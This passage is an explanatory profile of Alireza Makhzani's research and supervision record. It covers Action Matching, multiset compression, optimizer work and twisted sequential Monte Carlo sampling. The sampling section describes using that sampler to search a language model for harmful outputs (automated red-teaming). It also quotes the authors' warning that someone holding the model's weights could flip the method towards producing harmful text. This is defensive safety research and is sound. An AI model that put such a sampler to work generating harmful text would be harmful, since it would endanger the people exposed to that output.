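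With a strict threshold, the twists also learn nothing until the base model happens to produce a text that passes. The sampler's results also depend on the accuracy of its score. In one demonstration, it produced a story about a girl who hurts her thumb, and the classifier rated the story 88% likely to be toxic. The team thought this was probably because of negative words such as "hurt" and "cry". A developer who searched for harmful outputs this way could end up collecting harmless texts that the classifier had misrated.

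### The award and later work

Zhao and colleagues' paper appeared in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The conference's page lists it as an oral presentation, and Brekelmans reports on his website that it won a Best Paper Award.

Other groups, which did not include Makhzani, have since used similar methods to make models more capable. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used twisted SMC because existing ways of checking a model's solutions needed too many samples. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) used SMC to make text obey constraints, such as the rules of a programming language. According to a summary from Mila, small open models using this second method outperformed models more than eight times larger on tasks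 that included writing Python code and designing molecules.

The later work closest to AI safety is *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025). Its method, RePULSe, trains a proposal distribution to find low-reward outputs and then trains the language model to make them less likely. In a proof of concept, it gave a better trade-off between average performance and the probability of undesired outputs than other reinforcement learning methods. The acknowledgements mention Grosse's funding but not Makhzani's, while the 2024 paper's acknowledgements mention both. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Makhzani was not involved.

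### Public views on AI safety

The clearest statement on AI safety that bears Makhzani's name is the impact statement of the 2024 paper. In it, Zhao and colleagues write that the social consequences of recent advances in machine learning motivated the work. They expect better sampling to help developers steer models towards human preferences, estimate the probability of rare behaviours, and automate red-teaming, the deliberate search for harmful outputs before a model causes damage. They also call such work "a double-edged sword", because malevolent users with access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, could redirect the method towards harmful text with "a single sign change". They conclude that the likely benefits outweigh the risks.

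Makhzani made that statement jointly with three co-authors, and it doesn't show which parts reflect his own priorities. According to the paper, he and Grosse received support from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, but the grant doesn't establish his views. A web search for his name and AI safety finds no open letter, talk or interview in which he discusses the subject, though it could easily miss a signature on a long list or a remark in a recorded lecture.

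## Who has worked in his group, and on what?

Makhzani is on record as having co-supervised three people: the postdoctoral researchers Kirill Neklyudov and Rob Brekelmans, and Sicong Huang, then an undergraduate. He probably also supervised Daniel Severo's doctorate. His other frequent coauthors had different supervisors, or their supervisors are unknown.

### Supervision and later posts

| Person | Position | Supervisors | Later post |
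|---|---|---|---|
| Kirill Neklyudov | Postdoc, November 2021 to May 2024 | Makhzani and Alán Aspuru-Guzik | Assistant professor, Université de Montréal, and member of Mila |
| Rob Brekelmans | Postdoc, from 2022 or 2023 | Makhzani and Roger Grosse | On the job market in January 2026 |
| Sicong Huang | Undergraduate, until 2020 | Grosse, Makhzani and Sageev Oore | PhD student of Grosse and Jimmy Ba |
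| Daniel Severo | PhD student, degree dated 2025 | Not named, probably Makhzani and Ashish Khisti | Research engineer at Meta |
| Wu Lin | Postdoc at Vector, 2024 to 2025 | Not named | Assistant professor, University of Central Florida (UCF) |
| Stephen Zhao | PhD student | Grosse | None listed |
| Kuan-Chieh Wang | PhD student | Richard Zemel | Postdoc at Stanford, then Snap Research |

Neklyudov is the best-documented case, because his CV gives the dates and the supervisors. Brekelmans names Makhzani and Grosse on his website but gives no starting date. He finished his doctorate in 2022 and had a Vector affiliation by 2023. He already knew Makhzani by then, since dblp lists a joint paper from December 2020.

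Huang (2024) lists Makhzani in his CV as one of three advisers for his bachelor's degree. He and Makhzani contributed equally to the 2020 paper on measuring generative models by their compression rates. Huang began a doctorate with Grosse and Ba in September 2020.

Severo's case is less certain because he thanks "my advisors" in his thesis without naming them. His degree is in electrical and computer engineering, the department where Makhzani is an adjunct professor. He and Makhzani wrote five conference papers together between 2021 and 2024, four of them with Khisti, a professor at Toronto. The last has only Severo, Khisti and Makhzani as authors. The papers suggest that Khisti and Makhzani supervised him jointly, but they don't prove it.

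Lin earned his doctorate at the University of British Columbia with Mark Schmidt and Emtiyaz Khan, according to Vector Institute's *Wu Lin*. Neither that profile nor UCF's *Wu Lin* names his supervisor at Vector. Makhzani is the last author on both of their joint papers, a position often given to the senior researcher. But their first joint preprint appeared in December 2023, before the fellowship that UCF dates to 2024 and 2025, so the papers are weak evidence that Makhzani supervised him.

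Zhao and Wang were Makhzani's coauthors, not his students. Zhao names Grosse as his doctoral supervisor, and Grosse and Jakob Foerster as his master's supervisors. Wang names Zemel as his supervisor, and Snap Research's *Jackson (Kuan-Chieh) Wang* describes his later career. Makhzani and Wang worked in 2021 on model inversion, the study of how a trained model can reveal private information about its training data.

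### Moving a population from one snapshot to the next

Biologists can measure which genes are active in a single cell, but the measurement destroys the cell. To study development, they measure different cells at different times, which gives them snapshots of a changing population without the path of any one cell. In *Action Matching* (2022), Neklyudov, Brekelmans, Severo and Makhzani proposed a way to learn plausible movements from snapshots alone.

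The method trains a neural network to compute a function sₜ(x), called the action, which assigns one number to every state x at every time t. Its gradient ∇sₜ(x) points in the direction in which the action rises fastest, and serves as the velocity of a cell in state x. To simulate a cell, we start with one from the first snapshot and repeatedly take a small step of length h in time:

x → x + h∇sₜ(x)

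If the population changes smoothly enough, exactly one gradient field reproduces every snapshot. Call its action s\*. Ideally, training would minimise the average of ½‖∇s − ∇s\*‖² over cells and times, but nobody knows s\*. Expanding the square leaves only one term that contains both functions, ∇s·∇s\*. Its average is the rate at which the population's movement raises the average value of s, and samples are enough to estimate that. Apart from a constant that training cannot change, what remains is

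L(s) = E₀[s₀(x)] − E₁[s₁(x)] + ∫₀¹ Eₜ[½‖∇sₜ(x)‖² + ∂sₜ(x)/∂t] dt

where Eₜ is the average over the snapshot at time t. The first two terms favour an action that is low where the population starts and high where it ends. The squared gradient keeps the speeds from growing without limit. The last term stops the network from cheating by adding a number to the action that grows with time, which would lower the second term without moving anything.

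Suppose a cell's state is the activity of a single gene, and every cell's activity rises steadily by 2, so the average goes from 3 to 5. If we try actions of the form s(x) = ax, the objective is 3a − 5a + ½a², which is lowest at a = 2. The gradient of the action is then 2 everywhere, so the simulated cells move at the right speed, even though the calculation used only averages and didn't track individual cells.

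The simulated paths may differ from the real ones, because Action Matching picks the movement with the least kinetic energy among all those that fit the snapshots. For example, if cells were spread evenly around a ring and all moved clockwise, every snapshot would look the same, and Action Matching would leave the cells where they were. Persiianov and Korotin (2026), in *Discrete Action Matching*, point out more generally that snapshots don't determine the dynamics without further assumptions. Their method extends Action Matching to systems with a finite number of states, and they tested it on data from mouse embryos.

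Neklyudov and colleagues got their clearest result when they simulated how the distribution of an electron's position changes in an excited hydrogen atom. The average discrepancy between simulated and true samples was 0.00057 for Action Matching and 0.036 for the best version of the baseline, about 60 times as large. That version even used the exact gradients of the logarithm of each distribution, which users would normally have to estimate.

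On real cells the advantage was small. The team used a variant of Action Matching with added random motion to predict how cells in embryoid bodies, clusters of stem cells that mimic early development, would be distributed at four later times. It had the lowest error at two of them, and a competing method did at the other two. On small colour photographs, Action Matching scored 10.04 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 6.35 for Flow Matching and 3.71 for a diffusion model. Those two methods require information about how individual samples move between noise and data, whereas Action Matching requires only the samples. A baseline without that information scored 86.29.

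Another variant allows for cells that divide or die. Each simulated cell has a weight that can grow or shrink, and the same learned function gives both the cell's velocity and its growth rate.

Neklyudov and Brekelmans extended the method to optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Their *Wasserstein Lagrangian Flows* (2024), with Makhzani as last author, lets the user choose the cost of movement and can fit several snapshots at once. Brekelmans gives the paths of developing cells as an example. *Wasserstein Quantum Monte Carlo* (2023), also with Makhzani as last author, applies ideas from optimal transport to the Schrödinger equation for many interacting particles. Carrasquilla, who joined Vector in the same round of appointments as Makhzani, was a coauthor. According to Neklyudov, the method was also contributed to FermiNet, Google DeepMind's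 public software for quantum calculations.

### Storing data without its order

A list of ten distinct items records both the items and their order. For the rows of a database or the images in a training set, the order often doesn't matter. Ten distinct items have 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so specifying one takes log₂(3,628,800) ≈ 21.8 bits. An ideal code for the unordered collection is therefore about 21.8 bits shorter than an ideal code for the list. Repeated items reduce the saving because they leave fewer distinct orders. For example, a, b, b has only three.

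In his doctoral thesis, *Random Permutation Codes*, Severo (2024) explains the idea with a simple trick. Suppose the collection is ten different numbers from 1 to 1,000. The sender writes down nine of them, which can be arranged in 9! = 362,880 orders. The missing number has only 991 possible values, so the sender and receiver can agree in advance which order stands for which value. The receiver then deduces the tenth number from the order of the other nine. This saves about 10 bits, less than half of what is possible.

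Severo, Townsend and colleagues (2021), in *Compressing Multisets with Large Alphabets using Bits-Back Coding*, showed how to save nearly all of it. Makhzani and Khisti were among the coauthors. The encoder repeats two steps until no items are left:

1. Choose one of the remaining items, using bits from the message written so far as the source of randomness, and remove those bits from the message.
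2. Add the chosen item to the message.

Choosing one of ten items uses up 3.3 bits, choosing one of nine uses up 3.2, and all the choices together use up 21.8. The decoder works backwards to recover these bits. Once it has recovered an item and determined which others were still available, it can reconstruct the bits that led to that choice and put them back. The first choice saves nothing because there is no message yet to take bits from. A single collection of ten therefore saves about 18.5 bits, but the 3.3-bit loss occurs only once, however many collections follow.

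Earlier methods could already reach the ideal length, but their running time grew in proportion to the number of possible items. That makes them too slow for images, where the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The new method's extra work depends instead on how many items the collection contains.

The savings matter more when the items are small. For a collection of 1,000 distinct items, the method saves about 8.5 bits per item, which is 13% of a 64-bit identifier but a negligible part of a photograph. Severo and colleagues likewise expected the method to be useful for databases and JSON, a text format for structured data, but to give only marginal savings for large images and video.

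In the thesis, Severo extends the approach to networks and to groupings of items. For groupings, *Random Cycle Coding*, the 2024 paper with Khisti and Makhzani, uses the order of the items to record which ones belong together, so it doesn't have to store a label for each group. Severo tested the method on data for vector databases, which search for items with similar numerical descriptions. It saved more space than either of two versions of the earlier method, and needed less memory and computation.

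### Adam's square root

Adam is a widely used algorithm for training neural networks. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient. Leaving out minor corrections, it changes the weight by

−η m/√v

where η is the learning rate. If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another a steady gradient of 10, m/√v is 1 for both, and they move equally far.

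The square root is hard to justify if we think of Adam as a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss. Such methods divide the gradient by the curvature, and v can serve as a rough estimate of the curvature. Dividing by v also makes the step independent of the weight's units. If we measure the weight in centimetres instead of metres, the gradient becomes 100 times smaller and v 10,000 times smaller, so m/v becomes 100 times larger and describes the same distance. But m/√v stays the same, so the step covers only a hundredth of the distance.

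*Second-order Information in First-order Optimization Methods* (2019) had already asked why adaptive methods use the square root. Lin, Makhzani and four coauthors tested these methods without it in *Can We Remove the Square-Root in Adaptive Gradient Methods?* (2024). On convolutional networks, models trained with Adam-like methods often do worse on new data than those trained by plain gradient descent on small batches. Removing the root closed that gap. On transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the versions without the root performed as well as the usual ones. So the root does not seem essential to Adam's success.

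In a companion paper from the same year, *Structured Inverse-Free Natural Gradient Descent*, Lin, Makhzani and colleagues removed the matrix inversions from KFAC, an established second-order method. This made KFAC more numerically stable, and they also reduced its memory use.

### The group now

Available sources do not show whether Makhzani has a group today, who is in it, or what he does in his adjunct post. His Vector Institute profile lists no members or courses, and a web search found no group page or personal homepage.

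The most recent evidence that anyone works with Makhzani is Brekelmans's website, which in January 2026 still described the postdoc in the present tense. By June 2026 Brekelmans was not on the Vector Institute's staff list. He may have left, or the list may omit postdocs without named fellowships, since every postdoc on it holds one.

Makhzani's known publications stop at the end of 2024, his busiest year, with five conference papers. A search found no preprints by him from 2025 onwards. Some of his former coauthors have continued to publish with Grosse, without Makhzani. ML Anthology's *Zhao, Stephen* lists the 2025 paper by Zhao, Brekelmans and others on undesirable outputs, and ML Anthology's *Lin, Wu* lists a 2026 paper on two other optimizers, Shampoo and SOAP.

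ML Anthology includes those newer papers, so the gap in its list for Makhzani is unlikely to be just a delay in updating. He probably published nothing at the main machine learning conferences in 2025. The index would not show unpublished research, work inside a company or papers in other fields, and no source gives a reason for the gap.
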